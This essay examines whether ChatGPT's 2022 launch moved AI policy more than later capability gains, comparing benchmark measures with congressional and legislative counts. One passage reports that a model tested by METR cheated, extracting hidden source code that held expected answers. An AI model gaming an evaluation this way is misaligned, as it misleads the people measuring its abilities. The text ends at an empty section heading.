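# Why ChatGPT moved AI policy more than the larger capability gains that followed

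## What is the claim about ChatGPT and AI policy?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Within about a year, the US Congress had held hearings on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on the technology. A common account is that ChatGPT caused these policy responses. In a typical version, published in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the launch "caught the world off-guard" and made policymakers aware of harms ranging from concentrated power to biological weapons.

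ChatGPT was a modest engineering step. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a "sibling" of InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions. The company further trained a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but collecting the data slightly differently. The visible difference was in conversation. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT described a happy visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506 before describing a hypothetical visit. OpenAI called the release a research preview and asked for users' feedback. According to the common account, much stronger models came out over the next three years and governments took little notice.

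### The systems

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word of a document. After this training alone, it may answer a question in ways far from what the user wanted, so developers add a second stage. People rank several candidate replies, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they ranked highest. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, that model's abilities seemed to come mainly from the first stage, and the second did not improve its exam results. If the same was true of its predecessor GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, then in November 2022 OpenAI mostly added a better way of talking to a model it already had.

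A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. In a technical document on its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI (2025) describes the method as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, in which the model tries many lines of reasoning and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser, and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent can look up three competing firms and produce finished slides comparing them, while a chatbot can suggest how to make the comparison.

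The releases that matter for the comparison are these:

- 30 November 2022, ChatGPT: a free chat interface on a GPT-3.5 model.
- 14 March 2023, GPT-4: a stronger language model that also accepts images. OpenAI gave it to paying subscribers, with a cap on use, and put developers on a waitlist.
- 12 September 2024, o1-preview: the first of OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI (2024) offered it to paying ChatGPT users at 30 messages a week.
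- 20 December 2024, o3 announced: a stronger reasoning model, which OpenAI previewed at the close of a series of product announcements that TechRepublic's *OpenAI Recap* dates to 5–20 December. The public could not yet use it, though OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models.
- 16 April 2025, o3 released: OpenAI (2025) now presented it as a model that could also search the web, run code and analyse files while it reasoned.
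- 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent: an AI agent with its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) noted that ChatGPT's users could now, for the first time, ask it to act on the web.
- 7 April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview: a general-purpose model from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the company withheld it from general release and gave it to a group of launch partners and over 40 other organisations.
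- 2026, incidents with AI agents, which set off a new wave of political activity.

ChatGPT was the only model on this list that was free to anyone with a web connection on its first day. Casual users would also have had trouble seeing what the later models could do. OpenAI acknowledged that in ordinary conversation the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle", and when it launched o1-preview it said that the older GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common uses. The same post called o1 "a new level of AI capability" for complex reasoning. Because OpenAI was selling these models, a comparison of technical gains has to rest on tests rather than on the company's descriptions.

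### The terms

A *capability gain* is an AI system's measured improvement over the best earlier system on a stated test or index. *Novelty* is how far an event departs from what its audience expected, regardless of how large the technical advance was. ChatGPT could astonish a person who had never used a language model but seem routine to a researcher who had spent the year using InstructGPT.

*Salience* is the amount of attention an issue gets at a given time. That attention may come from the public, the press or officials, and it can rise in one group without rising in the others. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in the first two months after its launch. This count measures public attention only among Twitter users. They treat the launch as a *focusing event*,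 a sudden and visible event that brings an issue to the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how public and official attention can differ. Ordinary people could not try the model, but Anthropic was already discussing its offensive and defensive uses with US officials when it announced it.

*Policy attention* covers government hearings, speeches and statements, and bills introduced. One example is the March 2023 hearing where Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified on AI to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Policy output* covers the laws, regulations and binding orders that governments adopt, such as Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. In the week GPT-4 came out, *AI Spring?* (2023), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), already observed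 that "policy interest blooms, but concrete action lags behind". A *policy surge* is a sharp rise in either attention or output, measured by a stated count over a stated period. A count of laws does not measure how strict they are.

A *response function* is the rule in a forecast that turns some input into an amount of regulation or caution. Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) describes one in words, with capability as the input. Barnett expects the rules on AI systems to become stricter and wider in scope as the systems grow more capable. Another forecaster might use public attention or the harm that AI has done so far as the input.

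### Three statements in one

The claim about ChatGPT runs together three statements that need different evidence.

1. ChatGPT caused the policy surge of 2023.
2. Later and larger capability gains drew less reaction from governments.
3. Forecasts of how society will respond to AI should therefore take salience, rather than capability, as their input.

The statement about 2023 is a claim about causes, and ChatGPT is not the only candidate. GPT-4 followed it by fifteen weeks, so the summit, the executive order and most of that year's hearings came after both. Some direct evidence does favor ChatGPT. Stanford HAI quotes Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, using it as his example of the new technology in the week his government announced a task force on such models. But the work of people who had worried about AI for years may also have mattered. Barnett credits the events of 2023 mainly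 to progress in language models, not to any special push by these people. In a reply to Barnett's essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that the policy actions "did not 'just happen'" and that a huge amount of effort went into them. The commenter also dates a Chinese regulation on recommendation algorithms to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, which suggests that at least some governments began regulating AI without its influence.

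Showing that later gains drew less reaction requires measuring, for each release, both the gain on a specified test and the reaction by a specified count. A release can look neglected if the count includes only hearings, speeches and bills, because it would miss officials' other work on that release. For example, by the time of o1-preview, OpenAI had signed agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which the two governments founded after ChatGPT's launch, and had begun giving them early access to a research version of the model.

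People sometimes even call the surge in political activity after ChatGPT the biggest that AI has produced. The political response to the agent incidents makes that doubtful. A larger reaction in 2026 would not change ChatGPT's role in 2023, but the claim about neglected capability gains would then apply only to the models of 2024 and 2025.

### Why the advice to forecasters does not follow

Suppose the evidence bears out both historical statements. A forecaster would still lack a good reason to drop capability for salience.

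One practical difficulty is that salience is hard to predict, so it may explain past policy very well and still be of little use in a forecast. A forecast of regulation in 2030 based on salience requires an estimate of salience in 2030, and the history of ChatGPT does not provide one. Hardly anyone expected a research preview to attract much attention, which is part of what made it novel. Researchers can at least measure capability across a series of models and extend the trend, though it may not continue.

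Capability may also affect policy through salience. A model becomes good enough for ordinary people to hold a conversation with it, a company puts it on a free web page, people are startled, the press writes about it, and legislators take notice. Attention is the more immediate cause of the policy, but capability starts the sequence. The policy response might then depend on whether a system has crossed a threshold that outsiders can see, and hardly at all on the size of the latest gain. A response function with capability as its input could represent this if it had steps instead of a steady slope.

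Governments had also just acted on AI when the reasoning models came out, and one that had recently founded a testing institute had less left to do. Even a second ChatGPT might have drawn a weaker reaction in 2024 than the first did. Laws also take years to pass, so part of the response to the gains of 2024 could come in 2026 and look like a response to something else. Comparing dates can't separate these explanations, because there were only about half a dozen releases and they differed in price, access and political timing.

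It also matters which response the forecaster wants to predict, because salience might predict the number of hearings very well but the number of binding rules poorly.

Barnett's essay shows that the history fits more than one conclusion. Writing in November 2023, during the surge, he remarked that all of it had happened while AI was still "relatively harmless" and its economic effects were tiny. He inferred that governments would keep tightening the rules as the systems improved, not that policy follows attention. The models of 2024 and 2025 test that expectation. A weak reaction to them would count against a version in which rules promptly follow every gain, but it would not establish what policy does respond to.

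### Why forecasters of AI risk care

Any estimate of the danger from advanced AI includes an estimate, stated or implied, of whether society will act before serious harm occurs. For example, a forecaster might give a 40 per cent chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive, and a 50 per cent chance that society will then fail to prevent one, which makes the overall risk 20 per cent. If a wave of new rules persuades the forecaster to halve the chance of failure, the risk falls to 10 per cent, even though the technology has not changed.

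A small example comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' ended at 0.12 per cent. One of the main sources of disagreement was how adequately society would respond. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to greater attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Three people is a small sample, and the model they named was not ChatGPT. Still, they treated rising attention as a reason to think the risk was lower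 several months before the summit or the executive order. They would have had much less reason to lower their estimates if they had expected the attention to fade within a year or two.

Forecasters disagree about how strongly society would respond to harm from AI. Barnett describes an "assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI risk, in which society fails to notice the danger or does little about it. One of his examples is a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which an AI-made virus kills about a thousand people and the news fades within a few days, as quickly as that of an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills, and that they would be far more alarmed by harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. Barnett sides with Schubert, and expects the strictness of regulation to depend on how capable AI is. The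 three would predict quite different amounts of regulation after the same incident in the same year.

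## How large were the capability gains after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT was only slightly more capable than the models OpenAI was already selling to programmers, but it was far more accessible. Larger capability gains came with GPT-4 in March 2023 and with the models of the following three years. How much larger depends on the measure, and one widely used estimate doubled when its makers revised the test tasks.

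### What was new in ChatGPT

To train ChatGPT for dialogue, OpenAI first had people write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. It mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue, and trained a GPT-3.5 model on the mixture. For the ranking stage that followed, OpenAI built a reward model, a program that estimates how highly a person would rank a reply. It repeated this stage several times.

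Before ChatGPT launched, programmers could already pay to use similar models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. GPT-3 had been available this way since 2020 and InstructGPT since January 2022. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the team had started from the same language model as InstructGPT. The name GPT-3.5 made this continuity harder to see. AIwire (2022) noted at the launch that OpenAI had not previously announced an update with that name.

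OpenAI had not pitched any earlier version to the public. ChatGPT needed only a browser and a free account, and people could write to it as they would to a colleague. Alan Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022) reports that GPT-3 gained a million subscribed users within two years, while ChatGPT gained a million users within five days and 100 million within two months. The comparison is loose, since one GPT-3 subscriber might be a firm with thousands of customers.

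Capability and access can increase independently. If OpenAI had released the model behind ChatGPT only through its API, the capability gain would have been the same, but access would have barely increased. The GPT-4 release was nearly the opposite of the ChatGPT release, because OpenAI made a much stronger model available to far fewer people.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams written for people. On a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which qualifies lawyers in many American states, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298. OpenAI described this as a move from around the bottom tenth of test takers to around the top tenth. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 answered 70.0 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 86.4 per cent, so the share of wrong answers fell by more than half.

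GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile was probably too high. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez argued that a figure near the 90th percentile fits the February sittings in Illinois, where many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. Compared with July candidates, he estimated, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how OpenAI had graded the essays. These criticisms don't reduce GPT-4 to GPT-3.5's level, but they make the best-known number of 2023 a poor guide to how the model compared with lawyers.

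The gap was narrower in everyday use. In a trial described in the same technical report, raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 per cent of 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and the API.

Exams like these soon stopped being useful for measuring later models. A model that scores 86 per cent on MMLU can gain at most 14 points, however much it improves. Comparing GPT-4 with the reasoning models therefore requires a measure that leaves more room for improvement.

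### How the time horizon and the ECI work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and for some it has to rely on estimates. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve of this form:

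P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the value of t at which its predicted chance of success is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

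The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Each benchmark has its own steepness α. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the known results, so it can place two models on one scale even if they have few tests in common. The fit does not determine the units, so Epoch set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

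In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. It did not re-test GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so their values come from the original suite.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, 2025 suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite | ECI |
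|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 36 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | about 19 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | 142.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 147.1 |
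| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | – | 166 or 167 |

The values are less exact than they look. METR's 95 per cent interval for o3 on the newer suite runs from 74 to 201 minutes, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. Epoch's figures also vary slightly between editions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Astra at 166, while another Epoch table lists it at 167.

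### From GPT-3 to o3

Between GPT-4 and o3, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 121 minutes, which is about 35-fold, or roughly five doublings in 25 months. On the older suite, it grew from 5.4 to 94 minutes, which is 17-fold, or about four doublings. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tasks. The horizon grew about four-fold, or two doublings, from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and about nine-fold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

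The ECI shows similar gains after GPT-4, rising 21.3 points between GPT-4 and o3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critical essay on such measures, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, 21.3 points would be a little over four doublings.

These gains accumulated over many releases, but a capability gain in the strict sense is an improvement over the best earlier system. o3 doubled the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 had less than twice the horizon of o3. Even o1-preview, the first reasoning model, had less than twice the horizon of an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which METR puts at about 11 minutes on the newer suite. No release from o1-preview to GPT-5 matched the nine-fold jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

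Unlike the other measure, the ECI shows a leap when reasoning models arrived. On that index, o1 scored nearly 13 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while o3 added 4.4 points to o1 and GPT-5 added 2.9 to o3. On both measures, o3 and GPT-5 were each moderate gains within a rapid overall rise. The claim that governments ignored "larger gains" is therefore much stronger for the whole period from 2023 to 2025 than for any one launch in it.

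A doubling of the time horizon may also represent a larger gain at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold gains.

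The flat stretch affects the 35-fold figure because about three of the five doublings between GPT-4 and o3 fall inside it, while both doublings between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 lie below it. Counting only the doublings outside the flat stretch, and assuming that difficulty rises equally fast on either side of it, gives about two doublings from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, a little under two from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about two from GPT-4 to o3. This calculation is crude and mixes two task suites, but it leaves open the possibility that the three steps were similar in size and that the raw horizons exaggerate o3's lead.

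It is clearer that the models of 2026 improved than by how much. The lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is sixteen hours, nearly eight times o3's horizon, a gain of about three doublings in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next set of results, using a suite with far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be almost 700 times GPT-4's horizon, but since the task suites differ, only the order of magnitude means much.

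### A measure that hardly registers reasoning models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues for instead comparing models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training, before developers tune them for conversation or reasoning (Pachocki, 2026). The measure, log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in the text. A lower score means better prediction.

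Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better) on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of the training data. One recent model scores about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent with GPT-4 and 47 per cent with the recent model.

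The graph is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, one of several weaknesses of the metric listed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI may also have changed how its models cut text into tokens, which would distort the comparison.

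The horizon and the ECI are better guides than perplexity to what the finished models could do. They contradict the conclusion one would draw from perplexity alone, that governments saw a real advance in early 2023 and then very little for almost three years. Using them instead of perplexity does not make ChatGPT look like a larger advance, because it shares its first stage of training with the GPT-3.5 series.

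### What the numbers leave out

All of these measures put models in a rough order, but they are much less reliable for judging how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this would take a scale like a thermometer's, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat, and that no measure of AI capability has that property. An ECI point certainly has no fixed social meaning. A five-point gain could let a model run a cyberattack unaided, or could make it better at olympiad problems that few people ever give it.

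The index also averages skills that improve at different speeds. Astra's mathematics score of 170 is a record, but its software engineering score of 164 trails the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's recent models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Someone who uses a chatbot for letters and recipes has no way of noticing this, but could see at once that ChatGPT held a conversation.

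AI's performance on real work has improved less than the benchmark charts suggest. Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI to calculate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours for the same success rate. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, and company experts probably work faster than the people METR timed, so differences in measurement explain part of the gap. But a trial at Epoch had a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

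Models are particularly weak at tasks that call for judgment. METR's newest evaluation asked them to design tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

Strong models can also distort the measurement by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, so readers could not tell from these charts how large its gain was.

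### Could any measure make ChatGPT the largest step?

No measure of capability used here shows ChatGPT to be a larger advance than the models that followed. The best case for it as a technical advance is that it was much better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked. Human raters could detect that kind of improvement, but most of it had come earlier with InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT inherited. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reported that raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

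One could instead credit ChatGPT with all the progress since GPT-3, because most people had never used the models in between. Its gain in horizon would then be four-fold, still well short of GPT-4's nine-fold gain over GPT-3.5. Only the rough correction for Fithian's flat stretch makes the two gains about equal, and even then ChatGPT's is not clearly larger.

ChatGPT does rank first if capability gains are measured by the best model an ordinary person can use for free and without technical skill. For most people, that had been at best a scripted customer-service bot or a voice assistant, and in one day it became a GPT-3.5 model. This measure is reasonable for judging what the public, or a legislator trying the technology at home, could see for themselves. By the same measure, GPT-4 and o1-preview made little difference on the day they were released, because OpenAI charged for both.

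## How large was the policy surge of 2023?

Policy attention to AI surged in 2023, but the largest rise in US policy output came in 2024. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI rose more than seven-fold, while the number of AI-related laws that countries passed worldwide fell by more than a quarter. Both figures are from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford HAI.

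### The yearly counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 18 witnesses testified at congressional AI hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The chart has no printed number for 2024, but the count must have been below 102, because Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) describes it as falling in 2024 and then rising to 102.

Two other measures of policy attention are AI bills introduced in Congress and mentions of AI in legislative records worldwide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* include both, along with counts of policy output. The table lists the two editions' figures separately where they disagree. A dash marks a year with no printed figure.

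| Count | Edition | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 2026 | 18 | 131 | below 102 | 102 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 2024 | 88 | 181 | – | – |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 2025 | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide | 2024 | 1,247 | 2,175 | – | – |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide | 2025 | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
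| US federal regulations on AI | 2025, 2026 | about 16 | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| US state laws on AI | 2025, 2026 | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| National laws on AI worldwide | 2024 | 39 | 28 | – | – |
| National laws on AI worldwide | 2025 | – | 30 | 40 | – |

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a summary of the 2024 edition, reports that the number of regulations grew by 56.3 per cent in 2023. The 2022 figure of 16 is calculated from that growth rate and the 2023 total of 25. Regulations here are documents in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that contain the words "artificial intelligence". They include presidential orders as well as agencies' rules.

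From 2022 to 2023, the number of witnesses grew by a factor of 7.3, bills in Congress by 2.1, legislative mentions by 1.7 and federal regulations by 1.6. National laws worldwide fell to 0.7 times their 2022 number. The seven-fold rise and the fall in national laws both come from the same institute, so its data can be cited to describe 2023 as either a surge or a bad year for AI legislation.

Some of the growth in 2023 would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Mentions of AI in legislatures had already increased nearly 6.5 times between 2016 and 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). That is equivalent to steady growth of about 37 per cent a year, and another year at that rate would have raised mentions from 1,247 in 2022 to about 1,700. The actual number was 2,175, so only about half of the rise was above the earlier trend. The witness count,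 by contrast, had been low and roughly flat from 2020 to 2022.

### One comparison, three ways

A reader can compare a count over time by its *level* (the number in a given year), its *yearly change* (that number minus the previous year's), or its *ratio* (that number divided by an earlier year's). The counts of witnesses and state laws look quite different depending on which measure the reader chooses.

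In absolute numbers, congressional witnesses peaked at 131 in 2023 and were down to 102 in 2025. State laws rose from 49 in 2023 to 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. By these counts, Congress was losing interest while the states were doing more than ever.

The number of witnesses before Congress and the number of new state laws each had one big yearly jump, and the jump in laws came a year later. Congress heard 113 more witnesses in 2023 than in 2022, and at least 30 fewer in 2024 than in 2023. The states passed 82 more laws in 2024 than in 2023, but only 19 more in 2025 than in 2024. The annual number of federal regulations followed the states' pattern, rising by about 9 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, then falling by one in 2025.

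The ratio depends on the starting year. The 2025 witness count was 22 per cent below the peak but still 5.7 times the 2022 count, so Congress did not return to its earlier level of interest. Ratios also make growth from a small base look dramatic. An extra 113 witnesses multiplied a count of 18 by more than seven, whereas an extra 113 legislative mentions would have raised the 2022 worldwide total by only 9 per cent.

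Hearings peaked before output did, but other kinds of attention kept rising after 2023. According to the 2025 edition, bills proposed in Congress rose from 171 in 2023 to 221 in 2024, and legislative mentions rose by 21 per cent. Congressional committee reports, which usually accompany bills sent to the full chamber, mentioned AI 48 times in 2023 and 136 times over the two-year Congress. That leaves about 88 mentions for 2024, if Stanford HAI did not revise the 2023 number.

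Federal lobbying on AI kept growing after 2023. *Generative Influence*, by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts the federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in each year: 1,332 in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. By 2025 more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists had worked on AI, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Companies and other groups pay lobbyists when they expect decisions that affect them, so the rise suggests that they still expected such decisions on AI.

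The kind of attention may have changed, with legislators first inviting people to explain the technology and then spending more of their time on bills. It is harder to tell whether overall attention in Congress has peaked, because the 2026 edition does not update the counts of federal bills or legislative mentions.

### Why editions of the Index disagree

Stanford HAI counted 2,175 legislative mentions of AI for 2023 in one edition of its report and 1,557 in the next, 28 per cent fewer. Between the two editions, it changed its coverage from 80 countries to 75 countries and territories, and began counting each legislative session once, however many times speakers mentioned AI in it.

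The change in method greatly reduced Britain's total but hardly affected Spain's. Britain had 1,490 mentions for 2016–2023 under the old method but 710 for 2016–2024 under the new one, although the second period is a year longer. Spain had 886 mentions up to 2023 and 1,200 up to 2024, and the difference is exactly the 314 that the 2025 edition lists for Spain in 2024. Comparing the 2022 figure in the older edition with the 2024 figure in the 2025 edition gives growth of 51 per cent over two years, which is less than the 74 per cent that the older edition gives for 2023 alone.

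The counts of national laws have a similar problem. Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index counted 37 laws for 2022 across 127 countries, and the next edition counted 39 across 128. The count for 2023 rose from 28 to 30 between editions, even though the later one covered fewer countries because some legislative databases were no longer accessible. These revisions are small, but the 2026 edition made a much larger change. It counted only laws in G20 countries and used data from another organisation, Digital Policy Alert, so its figure of 11 laws for 2025 isn't comparable with the 40 reported for 2024.

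The new method also finds laws differently. Earlier editions searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence". According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the new count also uses terms such as "machine learning", and combines automated searches with AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks. As a result, the running total for the United States fell from 27 laws for 2016–2024 to 25 for 2016–2025. Russia had 20 laws in the 2025 edition but is among the countries with "very few, if any" in the 2026 edition.

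The state-law series is more consistent. The totals for the 50 states add up to 265 laws for 2016–2024 in the 2025 edition and 416 for 2016–2025 in the next. The difference of 151 is almost exactly the 150 that Stanford HAI reports for 2025, so the counts of 49 for 2023, 131 for 2024 and 150 for 2025 can reasonably be treated as one series. The 2024 edition does not belong to it. That edition lists 38 laws for 2023 rather than 49, and its state totals for 2016–2023 add up to 96, while the 2025 edition implies 134. A second search had found many laws that the first one missed.

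### How many state laws were there?

Other organisations' totals for state AI laws in 2025 are fairly close to Stanford HAI's 150. MultiState.ai, which tracks state legislation, found 144, and *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) found 159. Stanford HAI counts only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it may miss some laws on deepfakes or automated decisions.

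The growth rates agree much less closely. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 99 state laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, an increase of 45 per cent. Stanford HAI's figures give an increase of under 15 per cent over the same period. The growth rates differ by a factor of three because the two counts, which are only six laws apart in 2025, are 32 apart in 2024.

Counts for 2026 so far cover only about half the year. Scott Babwah Brennen, who works on technology policy at New York University, found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The 2025 total of 159 covers the whole year, so it is not comparable. The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, counted 84 laws over almost the same period in *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child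 Safety* (2026), which covers 27 states to Brennen's 29. The gap of 25 laws between the two counts is about twice the fall from 121 to 109, so that fall is meaningful only within Brennen's own series.

### From a hearing to a law

A committee can arrange a hearing within weeks, but a federal law needs a draft, a sponsor, the approval of both chambers and usually the president's signature. A bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again in the next one. Members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, and one passed that year. In 2024 they proposed 221, and four passed. Much of the attention in Congress has produced no law, so not every hearing is an early sign of one.

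State legislatures pass a larger share of their AI bills. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI counted 150 state bills on AI in 2023, up from 61 the year before, and 38 of them became law. ChatGPT's timing also mattered. Many state sessions open in January and most have ended by July, so legislators who first took an interest in AI in December 2022 had only a few weeks to prepare for the 2023 sessions. They had about a year before the 2024 sessions, when the number of laws rose from 49 to 131.

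Besides delay, the 2024 presidential election may help explain that rise. That year, at least 12 states adopted their first rules on election deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that convincingly imitate a real person. Some of these laws might have passed in 2024 regardless of what happened in Congress in 2023.

Federal agencies act later because they write the detailed rules that carry out laws and presidential orders. The number of agencies issuing AI-related regulations doubled from 21 in 2023 to 42 in 2024. Biden signed his executive order, which assigned AI work to several agencies, at the end of October 2023, so most of its effects would have appeared in the 2024 count.

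### The effect of legislative calendars

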